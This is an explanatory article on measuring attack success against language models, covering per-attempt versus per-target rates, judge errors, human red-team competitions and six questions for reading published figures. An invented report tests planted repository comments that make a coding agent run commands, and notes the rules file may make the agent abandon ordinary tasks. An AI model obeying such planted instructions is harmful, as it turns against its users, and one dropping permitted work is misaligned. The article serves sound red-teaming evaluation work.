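A 1% rate per attempt and a 63% rate per target can describe the same system, so a report should state which one it gives. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these rates ASR@1 and ASR@N, where N is the number of attempts on each target.

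Real attempts are not independent in this way, partly because some targets are easier than others. Feng and colleagues model this by giving each target its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The table shows three made-up cases, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How the 1% is spread | Targets broken after 100 attempts each |
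|---|---|
| Every target has a 1% chance per attempt | 63% |
| Chances vary widely (Beta distribution with α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | about 22% |
| One target in 100 always falls, the rest never do | 1% |

The same pattern appears when models repeatedly try to solve a problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially for each problem, but the average across a set of problems falls much more slowly because the model almost never solves some of them.

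If repeated attempts don't influence one another, 63% is the highest possible value for an average rate of 1%. An adaptive attacker can exceed it by learning from each failure. A tester therefore can't calculate the result of an adaptive attack from a single-attempt rate and has to run the attack.

The same calculation applies to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks could count about 63% of targets as compromised after 100 attempts each, even if no attack worked. This is another reason to check successes by hand.

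Success rates per attempt are also less reliable when people carry out the attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Participants differed in skill and could submit as often as they liked, so a few persistent people could change the rate considerably.

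### Reading a published figure

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare careless use of attack success rates to a medical trial that measures survival after three years for one treatment and after two years for another. Both numbers may be correct, but they don't show which treatment is better. Six questions help a reader avoid this mistake:

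1. **Which model, and when?** Providers update models and agents, so an old rate may no longer apply.
2. **Which harness?** This is the software around the model, including any enforced controls that were on.
3. **What did the attacker know?** This includes whether the attacker had read the defence and could see its responses.
4. **How many tries?** Rankings can change with the number. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the attack method that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth.
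5. **What counted as success, and who judged it?**
6. **What was the baseline?** The reader needs the rate without the defence, and the amount of useful work with and without it.

#### An invented example

In an invented report, a company announces that its rules file "cuts successful prompt injections by 89%". In March 2026, the company planted comments from a public collection in 50 small repositories and made four attempts on each, with and without the file. The agent could run commands without approval. A program counted an attempt as successful if the agent ran the planted command.

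| Invented result | No file | Rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 36 of 200 (18%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Repositories with at least one success | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Attacked runs with the user's task completed | 168 of 200 (84%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |

| Question | Answer in the invented report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | "A leading model", March 2026 | Nobody can repeat the test or apply it to a particular model |
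| Harness | Approval off, other settings not given | The result may not apply to the product as people use it |
| Attacker's knowledge | None; the texts were fixed | Resistance to adaptive attacks is unknown |
| Tries | Four per repository | The rate per target is 8%, not 2% |
| Success | The agent ran the planted command | Insecure code doesn't count |
| Baseline | No file, but no neutral file | Any long file might have had some of the same effect |

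The 89% reduction is calculated correctly, since 4 successes are 89% fewer than 36. But with only 50 repositories, the 8% has a 95% interval of about 2% to 19%. Without the file, an 18% success rate per attempt would have broken about 55% of repositories if the attempts were independent. The actual figure was 40%, so the successes were concentrated in the more vulnerable repositories.

The company's announcement also omits that the share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 61%, so part of the improvement may have come from the agent doing less work of any kind. Running the agent with the file but without an attack would show whether the file also makes it abandon ordinary tasks, but the company reports no such runs.
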